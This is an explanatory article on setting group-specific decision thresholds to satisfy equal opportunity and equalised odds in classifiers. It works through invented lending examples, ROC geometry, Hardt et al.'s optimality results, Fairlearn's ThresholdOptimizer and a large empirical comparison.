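# Setting Decision Thresholds for Equal Opportunity: What Post-Processing Can and Cannot Correct

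## What does equal opportunity ask of a classifier, and what does a threshold do?

Equal opportunity is a fairness criterion for classifiers, the models that sort people into categories such as "will repay" and "will default". A classifier satisfies it when qualified people have the same chance of acceptance in every group defined by a protected attribute, such as race or sex. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) introduced the criterion and a way to meet it that changes only the cut-off score for acceptance, not the trained model.

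Lending is the usual example. A bank cannot know in advance who will repay, so it uses a model to turn what it does know (income, past payments, existing debts) into a score, R. A higher score means repayment is more likely. The outcome, Y, is 1 for a person who repays and 0 for one who defaults, and its recorded value is the label. Someone has to choose the definition of default. In the American credit data that Hardt and colleagues analysed, a person counted as a defaulter if any of their accounts went unpaid for 90 days or more during the next 18 to 24 months. G is the person's group, and a group's base rate is the share of its members with Y = 1.

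The threshold, t, turns the score, R, into a decision: the bank lends if R > t. *Attacking discrimination with smarter machine learning*, a companion page for lay readers by Wattenberg, Viégas and Hardt, uses the example of a bank that earns $300 on a repaid loan and loses $700 on a default. The bank lends to many people who default if its threshold is too low, and turns away many who would have repaid if it is too high. If the score equals the true chance of repayment, the best threshold is 0.7, because the bank breaks even on average where 300R = 700(1 − R).

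### Counting the errors

Suppose 250 people apply to this bank, 150 from group a and 100 from group b. Suppose also, unrealistically, that the bank lends to all of them once and waits to see who repays. The counts are invented.

| Score | Group a, repaid | Group a, defaulted | Group b, repaid | Group b, defaulted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 80 | 20 | 28 | 7 |
| 0.6 | 12 | 8 | 12 | 8 |
| 0.4 | 4 | 6 | 2 | 3 |
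| 0.2 | 4 | 16 | 8 | 32 |
| Total | 100 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

The base rate is 67% in group a and 50% in group b. With the threshold at 0.7, the bank accepts only people with a score of 0.8. The true positive rate is the share of people with Y = 1 whom the bank accepts, which is 80 of 100 (80%) in group a and 28 of 50 (56%) in group b. The true positive rate gap is the difference, 24 percentage points. The false positive rate is the share of people with Y = 0 whom the bank accepts, which is 20 of 50 (40%) in group a and 7 of 50 (14%) in group b.

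Studies differ in which outcome they call "positive", so anyone comparing their results has to check this first. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan point out in *Classification*, a chapter of their textbook on fairness, that work on loan default commonly makes the undesirable outcome the positive one, which swaps the meanings of the two kinds of error. Narla (2026), for instance, codes default as positive in both lending datasets of *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*.

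Now move the threshold down, one step at a time:

| Threshold | Group a, false positive rate | Group a, true positive rate | Group b, false positive rate | Group b, true positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 40% | 80% | 14% | 56% |
| 0.5 | 56% | 92% | 30% | 80% |
| 0.3 | 68% | 96% | 36% | 84% |

Each row gives one point per group on a graph with the false positive rate along the bottom and the true positive rate up the side. The line through a group's points is its ROC curve (for "receiver operator characteristic", a name from signal processing). The curve runs from the lower left corner, where the threshold is above every score and accepts nobody, to the upper right, where it is below every score and accepts everybody. Changing a group's threshold moves the group along its curve but doesn't change the curve itself.

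If the bank keeps the threshold at 0.7 for group a and lowers it to 0.5 for group b, both true positive rates are 80% and the gap closes. At that rate, group b has the lower false positive rate, so the score was not especially bad at separating group b's good risks from its bad ones. Group b's repayers fared worse under the common threshold because 22 of the 50 had scores of 0.6 or less, compared with 20 of the 100 in group a.

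### Three criteria

Write $\hat{Y} = 1$ for a yes from the bank. Equal opportunity requires the same true positive rate in every group:

$$P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=1, G=a) = P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=1, G=b)$$

It places no requirement on the treatment of people who would default. Equalised odds, the stricter criterion from the same paper, adds one, since both the true and the false positive rates must match:

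$$P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=y, G=a) = P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=y, G=b), \quad y \in \{0,1\}$$

Demographic parity leaves the outcome out altogether and requires the bank to accept the same share of each group:

$$P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid G=a) = P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid G=b)$$

The bank with thresholds of 0.7 and 0.5 satisfies only equal opportunity. Its false positive rates are 40% and 30%, and it accepts 67% of group a and 55% of group b. For more than two groups, *Group Fairness Meets the Black Box* (Xian, Wan and Zhao, 2025) measures violations of equal opportunity as the largest difference in true positive rate between any two groups.

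Demographic parity is the oldest and simplest of these ideas. Hardt and colleagues rejected it for reasons that go back to earlier work by Cynthia Dwork and others. One reason is that it does not guarantee fair treatment. A bank could choose its borrowers in group a carefully, choose the same percentage of group b more or less at random, and still satisfy demographic parity. This may happen without malice if a model has little data on group b. *Classification* adds that the carelessly chosen members of group b then perform worse, so the selection itself gives the group a bad record.

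They also object that demographic parity can make a classifier less useful. A bank that could foresee every outcome would lend to exactly the people who repay, 67% of group a and 50% of group b. These unequal rates would violate demographic parity, but a perfect classifier always satisfies equal opportunity and equalised odds. In the credit-score data, a lender kept 69.8% of its maximum profit under demographic parity and 92.8% under equal opportunity.

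The strength of this second objection depends on the base rates. In the simulation by Wattenberg and colleagues, where the two groups are equally likely to repay, equal opportunity is slightly less profitable than demographic parity. The objection also depends on taking the recorded outcome at face value. Someone who thinks past injustice produced the difference in base rates will see less merit in a classifier that reproduces that difference perfectly.

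### Why not ignore the group?

Hardt and colleagues argue that "fairness through unawareness", which means deleting the group attribute and holding everyone to one threshold, fails because of redundant encodings, other features from which a model can work out the group. The textbook's example is a visit to pinterest.com, which at the time of writing had a small correlation with being female in the United States. One such feature reveals very little, but a browsing history full of them identifies gender fairly well, so a model trained without the attribute can end up as practically the same classifier. Postal code and first language can likewise stand in for the group attribute in student records, as McConvey, Zhai and colleagues (2026) note in *Fairness Theatre*, a study of software that flags students at risk of dropping out.

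Even without such a proxy, ignoring group membership would not guarantee equal opportunity. The threshold of 0.7 was the same for every group and still left a gap of 24 points. In the credit data, Hardt and colleagues also found that with a single threshold, black people who would not default were much less likely to qualify than white or Asian people who would not default.

### Where an organisation can intervene

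A bank that wants to close the gap can work on the data, the training or the outputs. Pre-processing changes the records before a model learns from them, for example by giving some of them more weight. In-processing changes the training. Narla describes a version that trains the model alongside an adversary, which tries to recover the protected attribute from the model's predictions, and penalises the model each time the adversary succeeds. Post-processing leaves the finished model as it is and changes what the bank does with its outputs. Separate thresholds are the simplest example.

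In principle, changing how a classifier is trained (in-processing) is more attractive than altering its outputs. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, judges that in-processing typically gives the best trade-off between accuracy and fairness because the model is trained for both at once, though each method works only with particular kinds of model. Altering the data works with any model but may destroy real patterns, and altering the outputs often makes the predictions worse. Most of the research has also been on training. Benítez-Peña, Kolic and colleagues (2026), in *Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning*, cite an earlier review of 341 publications that counted 212 on training, 123 on data and 56 on outputs, with some overlap.

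An organisation that bought its model often has no such choice. The vendor retrains on its own schedule, or the buyer sends in records and gets back only predictions. McConvey and colleagues report that vendor contracts generally deny the buyer access to the training procedure, internal parameters and architecture. The buyer may still control the data it sends, but it cannot predict how changing that data will affect the model's behaviour. Users of closed language models are in a similar position. As Xian and colleagues explain, these users see the output text and at best the probabilities of individual tokens, so they cannot use methods that need the model's weights or internal values.

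It is evidently not rare for a bank to answer for decisions made with somebody else's model. *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (Wraight, 2026) reports that third parties supply just over half of the AI systems that matter most to the firms. The figure comes from the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a survey conducted with the Financial Conduct Authority. Only 24% of firms said they understood these systems in depth, according to *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网. About 100 firms completed the survey, all reporting on themselves, and it covers AI of every kind, so it does not show how many of the bought systems are credit scores.

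Such a bank has only the score, its own record of each applicant's group, and control over the threshold. To choose separate thresholds by the method of Hardt and colleagues, it also needs past outcomes, but it doesn't need access to the model's internals.

### Two meanings of calibration

"Calibration" in this literature can refer to the score or to the threshold. A score is calibrated if $P(Y=1 \mid R=r) = r$, so that 70% of the people with a score of 0.7 have Y = 1. The invented bank's score is calibrated in both groups. In the first table's row for 0.6, for example, 12 of 20 people in each group repaid. The ideal is the Bayes-optimal score, the true probability that Y = 1 given all the inputs available to the model. It is calibrated in every group whose membership can be identified from those inputs.

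*Leveraging Labeled and Unlabeled Data for Consistent Fair Binary Classification* (Chzhen, Denis and colleagues, 2019) follows the other usage, describing a group-dependent threshold as "recalibrating" the best unconstrained classifier. This changes the decision rule, so "adjusting the threshold" is a safer name for it. *Tuning the decision threshold for class prediction*, a manual page for the machine-learning library scikit-learn, distinguishes prediction from decision using a weather forecast, where estimating the chance of rain is a statistical problem and choosing whether to take an umbrella is a decision.

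Adding 0.2 to every score in group b and keeping the threshold at 0.7 results in the same loans as leaving the scores alone and lowering the group's threshold to 0.5. But the inflated scores would be false, since people with a new score of 0.8 would repay only 60% of the time. Lowering the threshold keeps the scores accurate, so the bank knows that it is lending to twenty more people with a 60% chance of repaying. If it gains $300 on each repaid loan and loses $700 on each default, it can expect to lose $2,000 on them.

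A calibrated score can still produce a gap in true positive rates. The bank's score was calibrated in both groups when the gap was 24 points. Calibrated scores are also common. In *Classification*, a standard model trained on American census data to predict income was close to calibrated in the three largest racial groups, though nobody had taken steps to calibrate it. When base rates differ, perfect calibration and equalised odds generally cannot both hold, so an organisation may have to give up one to get the other.

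The invented bank could close its gap with a single threshold change because its score was reliable and its labels were correct. Real gaps can come from a score that ranks one group's applicants hardly better than chance, or from a model whose internal representation has lost the information needed to tell those applicants apart. They can also come from labels that are wrong more often for one group than for another. In each case, a lender can usually still make the measured rates equal by choosing a threshold for each group, because it can move along each group's ROC curve until the true positive rates match. But this may not fix the underlying problem, which raises the question of which causes of a true positive rate gap a threshold can correct.

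## How are separate thresholds chosen after training?

The invented bank closed its gap in one step because group b's true positive rate at a threshold of 0.5 happened to equal group a's at 0.7. Such exact matches are rare with real scores. Many pairs of thresholds may also give equal rates, and some cost the bank more than others. Hardt and colleagues therefore use optimisation to find the decision rule with the lowest expected cost among all those that satisfy the criterion and use only the score and the group.

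### What the rule may use

They call such a rule a derived predictor. It depends only on the score R and the group G, though it may also use randomness. Two applicants from the same group with the same score therefore have the same chance of a loan, whatever else is in their files.

To choose the rule, the bank has to know how often each combination of score, group and outcome occurs. These are aggregate figures, so whoever does the calculation doesn't need the individual files. To apply the rule, the bank needs only each new applicant's score and group. The method treats the frequencies as exact, but they may be inaccurate if the bank has few past records from one of the groups.

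The bank also has to assign a weight to each of its two kinds of mistake, lending to someone who defaults and refusing someone who would have repaid. Without these weights, the problem has useless solutions, such as refusing everybody, which satisfies both equal opportunity and equalised odds because the approval rates are zero in every group.

### The region each group can reach

A single threshold puts a group at one point on its ROC curve. Choosing randomly between two thresholds makes more points available. If the bank applies a threshold of 0.7 to a random half of a group and 0.5 to the other half, the group's true and false positive rates are both midway between those of the two thresholds. By changing the proportions, the bank can reach any point on the straight line between the two thresholds' points on the curve.

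The same trick works with the two extreme rules, accepting everybody and accepting nobody. As *Classification* explains, mixing those two gives equal true and false positive rates, which is the diagonal of the graph and needs no score at all. By mixing thresholds the bank can reach everything between the diagonal and the curve, and if the curve has a dent, a straight line bridges it. In symbols, write the point for threshold t in group g as

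$$C_g(t) = \big(P(R>t \mid Y=0, G=g),\; P(R>t \mid Y=1, G=g)\big)$$

The region $D_g$ is the convex hull of these points, the smallest shape without dents that contains them all. It leaves out points below the diagonal, which are worse than guessing. No derived predictor can get above the region's upper edge, so the bank would need a better score to do that.

### Equal opportunity as points at the same height

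Equal opportunity holds when every group's point is at the same height on the graph, even if the points are at different distances from the left. At any height, the bank wants the leftmost point in each group's region, because a point further right means lending to the same number of good borrowers and more bad ones. That leftmost point is on the curve or on one of the straight lines that bridge its dents.

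Once the bank picks the common true positive rate, each group's threshold follows from it, so the bank has only one number to search for, however many groups there are.

The search is also easy because the cost is a convex function of the common true positive rate, so any local minimum is also the global minimum. As the bank raises one group's true positive rate, it first approves applicants with the highest scores, where there are few defaulters for each repayer, and then moves down to scores where there are many. Each additional percentage point therefore costs at least as much as the one before. This holds within each group, so it also holds for the total cost across groups.

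Hardt and colleagues use ternary search to find the rate with the lowest loss. They compute the loss at two trial rates, one a third and the other two thirds of the way along the range, and discard the outer third next to the rate with the higher loss. They then repeat this on the remaining range. Twenty rounds narrow the range to about 0.03% of its original width.

### A lender with two groups of 1,000

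Take a second invented lender whose scores are calibrated in both groups.

| Score | Group 1, people | Group 1, repay | Group 2, people | Group 2, repay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 300 | 270 | 100 | 90 |
| 0.7 | 300 | 210 | 200 | 140 |
| 0.5 | 200 | 100 | 200 | 100 |
| 0.3 | 100 | 30 | 200 | 60 |
| 0.1 | 100 | 10 | 300 | 30 |
| Total | 1,000 | 620 | 1,000 | 420 |

This lender earns $400 on a repaid loan and loses $600 on a default, so it breaks even at a score of 0.6. It expects to make $300 on each borrower with a score of 0.9 and $100 on each with 0.7, and to lose $100 on each with 0.5. With no equal opportunity constraint, it accepts everyone who scores 0.7 or higher and expects a profit of $170,000. Its true positive rate is then 77.4% (480 of 620) in group 1 and 54.8% (230 of 420) in group 2.

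Suppose the lender now accepts everyone in group 2 who scores 0.5 or higher. It then accepts 330 of the group's 420 repayers, or 78.6%, which is slightly above the 77.4% it needs to match. Any higher threshold accepts at most 230 repayers, because it excludes all 200 people who score exactly 0.5, 100 of whom will repay. To match 77.4%, the lender needs to accept about 325 repayers, including about 95 of those 100. It can't tell which of the 200 will repay, so it accepts each of them with a probability of about 95%, and on average rejects ten at random.

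Hardt and colleagues point out that if the ROC curves are continuous, each group has a single threshold that gives exactly the right rate, so in theory equal opportunity needs no such lottery. This lender needs a lottery only because its scores are so coarse. With hundreds of distinct scores, few people would fall in the band where approval is random.

But why 77.4%? The lender could have equalised the rates at some other level, and the search has to compare them:

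| Common true positive rate | Group 1 accepted | Group 2 accepted | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 54.8% | All at 0.9, 33% at 0.7 | All from 0.7 | $149,900 |
| 77.4% | All from 0.7 | All from 0.7, 95% at 0.5 | $151,000 |
| 78.6% | All from 0.7, 7% at 0.5 | All from 0.5 | $148,600 |

The best common rate is 77.4%, at which the lender keeps 89% of its original profit. That is only slightly more than it would keep at 54.8%, and the difference depends on the prices. With the first bank's prices, this lender would break even at 0.7, so borrowers in that band would bring in nothing on average. It could then equalise the rates at 54.8% without losing profit by turning away two thirds of group 1's applicants in the band, and group 2 would get no extra loans. This can happen because the method minimises the decision-maker's cost, and equal opportunity requires only that the rates match, whether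 the lower one rises or the higher one falls.

### Why equalised odds needs a lottery

Equalised odds also requires the false positive rate to be the same for every group, so all groups have to be at the same point on the graph, not just at the same height.

With one fixed threshold per group, the groups can have equal true and false positive rates only where their ROC curves meet. The curves always meet at the two corners, where the bank accepts nobody or everybody. Two curves may also cross at a useful point between the corners. With more than two groups, Small, Sokol and colleagues (2023), in *Equalised Odds Is Not Equal Individual Odds*, consider it highly unlikely that all the curves cross at one point.

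The bank therefore has to choose a point where the regions under all the groups' curves overlap. The best points are on the upper edge of the overlap, which at each false positive rate is as high as the lowest group's curve. If a group's curve is higher than the chosen point, the bank has to make worse decisions about that group than the score allows.

Hardt and colleagues bring a group down by mixing two thresholds, a lower one $\underline{t}$ and an upper one $\overline{t}$. If the bank applies the lower threshold with probability p, an applicant's chance of a loan is

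$$P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid R=r) = \begin{cases} 0 & r < \underline{t} \\ p & \underline{t} < r < \overline{t} \\ 1 & r > \overline{t} \end{cases}$$

The group's rates are then the weighted average of the two thresholds' rates, which lies on the straight line between them. That line runs below the curve because the curve bulges upwards. Two thresholds are always enough because the graph has only two dimensions.

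### When the model gives only a yes or a no

A buyer who gets only a yes or a no from the vendor's system can do no more than overrule some of the answers. A derived predictor then consists of four probabilities for two groups: the chance of a final yes for people to whom the model said yes, and for people to whom it said no, in each group. Write $p_{1,g}$ and $p_{0,g}$ for these chances in group g. If the model's own true and false positive rates are $T_g$ and $F_g$, the corrected rates are

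$$T'_g = T_g\, p_{1,g} + (1-T_g)\, p_{0,g}, \qquad F'_g = F_g\, p_{1,g} + (1-F_g)\, p_{0,g}$$

The region that a group can reach is now a parallelogram. Its corners are the model's point, the point for reversing every prediction, and the points for accepting nobody and accepting everybody.

Let $c_{FP}$ be the cost of accepting someone with Y = 0 and $c_{FN}$ the cost of refusing someone with Y = 1. The best correction solves

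$$\min_{p \in [0,1]^4} \; \sum_g \Big[ c_{FP}\, P(Y=0, G=g)\, F'_g + c_{FN}\, P(Y=1, G=g)\,(1 - T'_g) \Big]$$

$$\text{subject to} \quad T'_a = T'_b, \quad F'_a = F'_b$$

Equal opportunity omits the second constraint. The cost and the constraints are all linear in the four probabilities, so choosing the probabilities is a linear program, which standard software solves almost instantly.

Suppose that a vendor applies the threshold of 0.7 to the 250 applicants at the first invented bank and passes on only the yes-or-no answers. The model's false positive rate is 40% for group a and 14% for group b, and its true positive rates are 80% and 56%. Under the program's solution for equalised odds, the bank keeps a random 82% of the yeses in group a and refuses everyone else in that group. In group b, it keeps every yes and also accepts 22% of the applicants who received a no. Both groups end up with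 a true positive rate of 65.6% and a false positive rate of 32.8%.

The same bank does better if it has the score:

| Criterion | Expected profit, yes or no only | Expected profit, with the score |
|---|---|---|
| None | $13,500 | $13,500 |
| Equal opportunity | $10,500 | $11,500 |
| Equalised odds | $6,563 | $8,000 |

Under equal opportunity, having the score affects who gets a loan as well as how much money the bank makes. With the score, the bank closes the gap by lending to the twenty people in group b who have a score of 0.6. If it has only a yes or no for each applicant, it can't tell them apart from the people with a score of 0.2, and lending to a random sample of both would be expensive. The cheapest solution is then to refuse 30% of the people in group a whom the model approved, which lowers that group's rate to 56%. An organisation that wants to correct a model it bought therefore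 has good reason to ask the vendor for the scores.

The program may have more than one solution. *Equalized odds postprocessing under imperfect group information* (Awasthi, Kleindessner and Morgenstern, 2019) gives an example in which half of all people have Y = 1 and both kinds of error are weighted equally. Adding the same small amount to all four probabilities then raises the true and false positive rates equally, so the gain from more true positives cancels the loss from more false positives. Two organisations with the same data and aims could therefore accept different numbers of people while both using optimal solutions.

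Linear programs can also be used when an organisation will accept a small gap between groups, whereas the ternary search looks for exact equality. In *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, Cruz and Hardt (2023) formulate a linear program that allows the groups' rates to differ by up to a chosen amount, and they published it as a Python package called error-parity. The lender with two groups of 1,000 gives up about $19,000 for exact equal opportunity, but would give up about $14,800 if it tolerated a gap of five percentage points.

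Jiang and Dobriban (2025), in *Fair Classification by Direct Intervention on Operating Characteristics*, use the same regions to approximately satisfy several criteria at once. They first pick the best target point for each group inside its region, then find the mixture of thresholds that reaches the targets while changing as few of the original decisions as possible. Their criteria include predictive parity, which requires that the same share of accepted people have Y = 1 in every group. This constraint is not linear because the share is a ratio, so they fix the share at one value, solve the linear program, and repeat over a grid of values. The basic method is still in use. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) takes randomised post-processing of a fixed score as its benchmark, then examines what changes when the stakes of the classification change.

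### The credit-score study

Hardt and colleagues tried their method on American credit scores from 2003, with race as the protected attribute, divided into Asian, black, Hispanic and white groups. They describe the data as a sample of 301,536 scores, but according to the source, the Federal Reserve Board's *Report to the Congress on Credit Scoring* (2007), that is the number of people in the sample, about a fifth of whom had no score. *Classification* counts 174,047 people in the four groups who had both a score and an outcome, of whom 133,165 were white and 7,906 Asian.

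Some of the group labels are estimates. Before 1981, the application form for a Social Security card offered only "white", "black" and "other". For people who had applied only on the old form, the Federal Reserve Board used a statistical model to predict whether they would have chosen one of the newer categories, such as Hispanic or Asian.

The study's lender is hypothetical. Lenders at the time commonly required a score of 620 for their best rates, and at that score 82% of people did not default on any of their accounts. Hardt and colleagues took 82% as the point where lending breaks even, which makes a bad loan about 4.6 times as costly as a missed good one. They then computed the most profitable thresholds under each of five rules:

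| Rule | What it requires | Share of maximum profit |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum profit | Nothing; each group's threshold is the score at which 82% of that group do not default | 100% |
| Race-blind | One threshold for everybody | 99.3% |
| Equal opportunity | Same true positive rate | 92.8% |
| Equalised odds | Same true and false positive rates | 80.2% |
| Demographic parity | Same share accepted | 69.8% |

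The most profitable rule uses race to predict repayment more accurately, but a race-blind rule loses only 0.7% of the maximum profit. Equal opportunity costs the lender 7.2% and equalised odds 19.8%. The score was most accurate for white people. The lender can still use that accuracy under equal opportunity, but under equalised odds it has to classify every group as poorly as the group for which the score works worst.

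These percentages depend on one choice of prices and one definition of default. Default on any account is much more common than default on a particular new loan, which happened only about 2% of the time at a score of 620. Hardt and colleagues chose the broader definition because it brings out the difference between the two criteria. *Classification* adds that the published data are aggregates, so nobody could retrain the score to meet a criterion, and the profit estimates under each constraint may be too low. How much retraining could improve them depends on how close the score is to Bayes-optimal.

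The costs of equalised odds do not fall only on the lender. Small and colleagues applied the two-threshold method to the same data, with the scores on a scale from 0 to 100. They aimed for the common point closest to a perfect classifier, not the most profitable one, and arrived at these thresholds:

| Group | Refused below | Accepted from | Chance of a loan in between |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 25 | 50 | 50% |
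| Black | 23.5 | 85 | 97.2% |
| Asian | 35.5 | 49 | 72.8% |
| Hispanic | 30 | 30 | No lottery |

The Hispanic group needs no lottery because its curve is the lowest at the chosen point, and the other groups are lowered to match it. A white applicant with a score of 49.5 has the same 50% chance of a loan as one with a score of 25, who is 6.6 times as likely to default. At 24.5 the chance drops to zero, although the risk of default is only 1.03 times the risk at 25. Small and colleagues also object that some chances of a loan are open to only one group, since no white applicant has a 97.2% chance and no black applicant has a 50% chance.

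Their remedy keeps the lottery but replaces the flat probability between the thresholds with a smooth curve that rises with the score, from zero at the lower threshold to one at the upper. They also choose new thresholds to suit the curve. A white applicant with a score of 49.5 then has between 2.6 and 5.25 times the chance of one with a score of 25, depending on the curve. Accuracy hardly changed, and the groups' error rates stayed practically equal. The curve avoids the crudest feature of the two-threshold rule, which ignores differences in score between the thresholds, but chance still decides the outcome for many people, and their odds still depend on their group.

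### ThresholdOptimizer

Most people who use the method don't need to program it themselves. Fairlearn, an open-source Python library, includes ThresholdOptimizer, which follows the procedure of Hardt and colleagues and wraps around any model compatible with scikit-learn. The user supplies records with features, outcomes and groups, and chooses a constraint and an objective. The default constraint is demographic parity, so a user who wants equal opportunity has to choose "true_positive_rate_parity" instead.

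The tool replaces the ternary search with a grid. By default, it tries 1,000 values across the range of possible common rates, computes the objective at each, and keeps the best. The objectives include accuracy and balanced accuracy (the average of the true positive rate and the true negative rate), but users can't set a cost for each kind of error. A lender that loses $600 on a default and earns $400 on a repaid loan can't enter those figures directly.

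The tool retrains a finished model before choosing thresholds unless the user sets "prefit" to true. Another setting controls whether the tool works from the model's scores or its yes-or-no answers. Before version 0.7, it always used the output of the model's "predict" method, which for a classifier is the yes-or-no answer. Since version 0.10, it has looked for scores first. This choice may affect profit, as the two invented figures under equal opportunity, $11,500 and $10,500, illustrate.

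Fairlearn's user guide gives the example of a model that predicts whether diabetes patients will return to hospital, with sex as the protected attribute. Equalising true positive rates gives women with a score above 0.110 a positive prediction, and women between 0.096 and 0.110 receive one with a probability of 37.1%. For men the threshold is 0.104, with a narrow band below it where the probability is 0.2%. As with accepting 95% of a score band, this randomisation makes the rates match exactly. Since version 0.13, users can allow a small gap between the rates instead, except under equalised odds.

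For equalised odds, the tool lowers a group's curve differently from Hardt and colleagues. With some probability, it ignores a patient's score and decides at random. In the guide's example with race as the protected attribute, it does this for 44.5% of Asian patients, whose curve is the highest, and 7.1% of white patients. These random decisions are yes 51.1% of the time. An Asian patient with the lowest possible score therefore still has a 23% chance of a yes, and one with the highest possible score has a 22% chance of a no. Randomising between two ordinary thresholds could reach the same group rates while guaranteeing a yes above the upper threshold and a no below the lower one. An audit of error rates alone would not detect the difference.

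At decision time, ThresholdOptimizer's "predict" function requires each person's group and the features from which the model computes the score, but not the outcome. A lender that does not collect its applicants' race therefore cannot use the tool to equalise true positive rates by race, even if it has excellent records of race for the past borrowers whose data it used to set the thresholds. The tool's decisions also involve random draws, so the same applicant may get a yes on one run and a no on the next unless the user fixes the random seed.

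## When is adjusting thresholds the best correction available?

Hardt and colleagues proved that no training method can beat separate thresholds if the score is Bayes-optimal, although Ferrara's preference for in-processing suggests that adjusting thresholds is second-best.

### Why the score and the group can be enough

For an applicant with features x in group g, the Bayes-optimal score is

$$R^*(x,g) = P(Y=1 \mid X=x, G=g)$$

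According to the theorem, some derived predictor, which uses only R* and G, has the lowest expected loss among all classifiers that satisfy equal opportunity, including those that use every feature in complex ways. The same is true for equalised odds, demographic parity and any other criterion that depends only on how often each combination of outcome, group and decision occurs. The theorem does not cover criteria that compare individual applicants by their features.

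The proof takes any rival classifier and builds a derived predictor that performs exactly as well. Suppose 20 applicants in group b each have a 60% chance of repaying, and the rival accepts the ten who own their homes and refuses the ten who rent. The bank expects six of its ten borrowers to repay. If a lottery instead accepted each of the 20 applicants with a probability of 50%, the bank would still, on average, make ten loans and have six repaid. Home ownership makes no difference because the score already takes it into account. If the owners were more likely to repay, they would have higher scores than the renters.

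The same replacement works at every score in every group. An applicant with score r in group g gets the decision that the rival would have made for a randomly chosen person with the same r and g. This preserves the error rates because, given R* and G, the other features say nothing more about the outcome:

$$P(Y=1 \mid X=x, R^*=r, G=g) = r$$

The new rule therefore has the same true positive rate, false positive rate and expected loss as the rival, but uses only the score and the group. The best derived predictor must be at least as good as this new rule. As the geometry of the ROC curves showed, that predictor uses either one threshold or a mixture of two for each group.

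This argument requires a Bayes-optimal score, and a calibrated score may not be one. If a bank gave everyone in group b a score of 0.5, the group's base rate, the score would be calibrated, but a classifier that used income and past payments could separate repayers from defaulters much better than any threshold on that score. The Bayes-optimal score also uses group membership, so a model trained without the group attribute may be suboptimal even if it makes perfect use of everything else.

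### How close does the score have to be?

No real score is exactly Bayes-optimal, so Hardt and colleagues also worked out how much a lender can lose by starting from an imperfect one. They measure the imperfection with the conditional Kolmogorov distance:

$$d_K(R,R^*) = \max_{g,y}\,\sup_t\,\big|P(R>t \mid G=g,Y=y) - P(R^*>t \mid G=g,Y=y)\big|$$

Computing it means applying the same threshold to both scores and comparing the shares of a group's repayers who pass. If 80% of group b's repayers have R above 0.5 and 77% have R* above 0.5, the difference is 0.03. The result is the largest such difference across all thresholds, all groups, and both repayers and defaulters.

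Scale the costs so that no mistake costs more than 1. The best fair classifier derived from R then satisfies

$$\text{expected cost} \le \text{lowest possible cost for a fair classifier} + 2\sqrt{2}\; d_K(R,R^*)$$

With a distance of 0.01, the excess is at most 0.028. If both kinds of mistake count as a loss of 1, that is at most 2.8 extra mistakes per 100 people. For the first invented bank, whose worst mistake costs $700, it is at most $19.80 per applicant, or about $4,950 for all 250, a large share of the $11,500 the bank expects to earn under equal opportunity. With a distance of 0.1, the limit rises to 28 extra mistakes per 100 people, which is too loose to guarantee much.

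The actual loss may be far smaller than the bound. Squaring every Bayes-optimal score, for example, can produce a large distance, but it leaves the ranking of applicants and the ROC curves unchanged, so a lender that adjusts its thresholds loses nothing. The distance also depends on the worst case, so a score that is within 0.01 of the ideal for a large group and 0.1 away for a small one has a distance of 0.1. Nobody can calculate the distance for a real model, because the true probabilities are unknown, so the bound can't be used to certify a particular score. It is still a good reason to start from the most accurate score available.

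A classifier can be optimal among fair classifiers and still be inaccurate. Suppose the first bank's scores are Bayes-optimal. Thresholds of 0.7 and 0.5 are then the most profitable way to satisfy equal opportunity with the information the bank has. The bank still lends to 35 people who default and refuses 30 who would have repaid, so it makes the wrong decision for 26% of applicants. If its features contained no information about repayment, each applicant's Bayes-optimal score would be their group's base rate, 67% or 50%. Both are below the break-even point of 70%, so the optimal fair policy would be to lend to nobody. The bank would need more informative features to do better.

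### When training has the advantage

*Attainability and Optimality* (Tang and Zhang, 2022) seems to contradict this result. It proves that, for equalised odds, a classifier trained under the constraint always performs at least as well as one obtained by post-processing.

The two results start from different information. Tang and Zhang's proof lets the training method use all the features but assumes that post-processing starts from the model's yes-or-no answers, the same restriction that cost the first bank $1,000 under equal opportunity. Tang and Zhang agree that post-processing the Bayes-optimal score is optimal, and they describe the two results as complementary. When they compared several methods using logistic regression, post-processing had the smallest violation of equalised odds but not the lowest error.

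In theory, whether adjusting thresholds is the best correction depends on whether real scores are close enough to Bayes-optimal, and only experiments can determine that. Woodworth and colleagues constructed cases in which post-processing a trained model works poorly, but such cases might be rare in practice.

### Eleven thousand models

In the largest experiment discussed here, Cruz and Hardt trained 11,000 models and found that, on every dataset, adjusting thresholds on the most accurate model matched or beat every other method they tried.

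Cruz and Hardt used gradient boosting (which adds up many small decision trees), random forests, neural networks and logistic regression. They trained each kind of model without any fairness method and also combined it with five fairness methods. Two of these methods change the data, either by learning a new representation of it or by removing correlations with the protected attribute. The other three change the training. Not every method works with every model, so there were 20 pairings in total. For each dataset, they trained 50 versions of each pairing with randomly chosen settings, to give the rival methods a good chance of reaching their best results.

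Cruz and Hardt's main data came from the 2018 American Community Survey, a large census survey, with race as the protected attribute. They ran all five prediction tasks with four racial groups, and again with only the two largest, white and black. They added a sixth dataset of 49,075 records from a survey of medical spending. The experiments tested post-processing under equalised odds, which is a stricter requirement than equal opportunity.

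Earlier studies had often reported that newer methods beat post-processing. Cruz and Hardt identified two errors in such comparisons. One is comparing methods that leave different gaps between the groups' error rates. Researchers usually applied post-processing to make the error rates exactly equal, while most training methods made them only roughly equal, which reduces performance less. For the lender with two groups of 1,000, a training method that left a gap of five percentage points and earned $153,000 would look better than thresholds that removed the gap and earned $151,000, but thresholds that allowed the same five-point gap would earn about $155,200.

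To remove this error, Cruz and Hardt gave post-processing the same slack as its rivals. Write $(F_g, T_g)$ for group g's false and true positive rates. Their linear program finds the lowest expected cost subject to

$$(F_g,T_g) \in D_g, \qquad |F_a-F_b| \le r, \qquad |T_a-T_b| \le r$$

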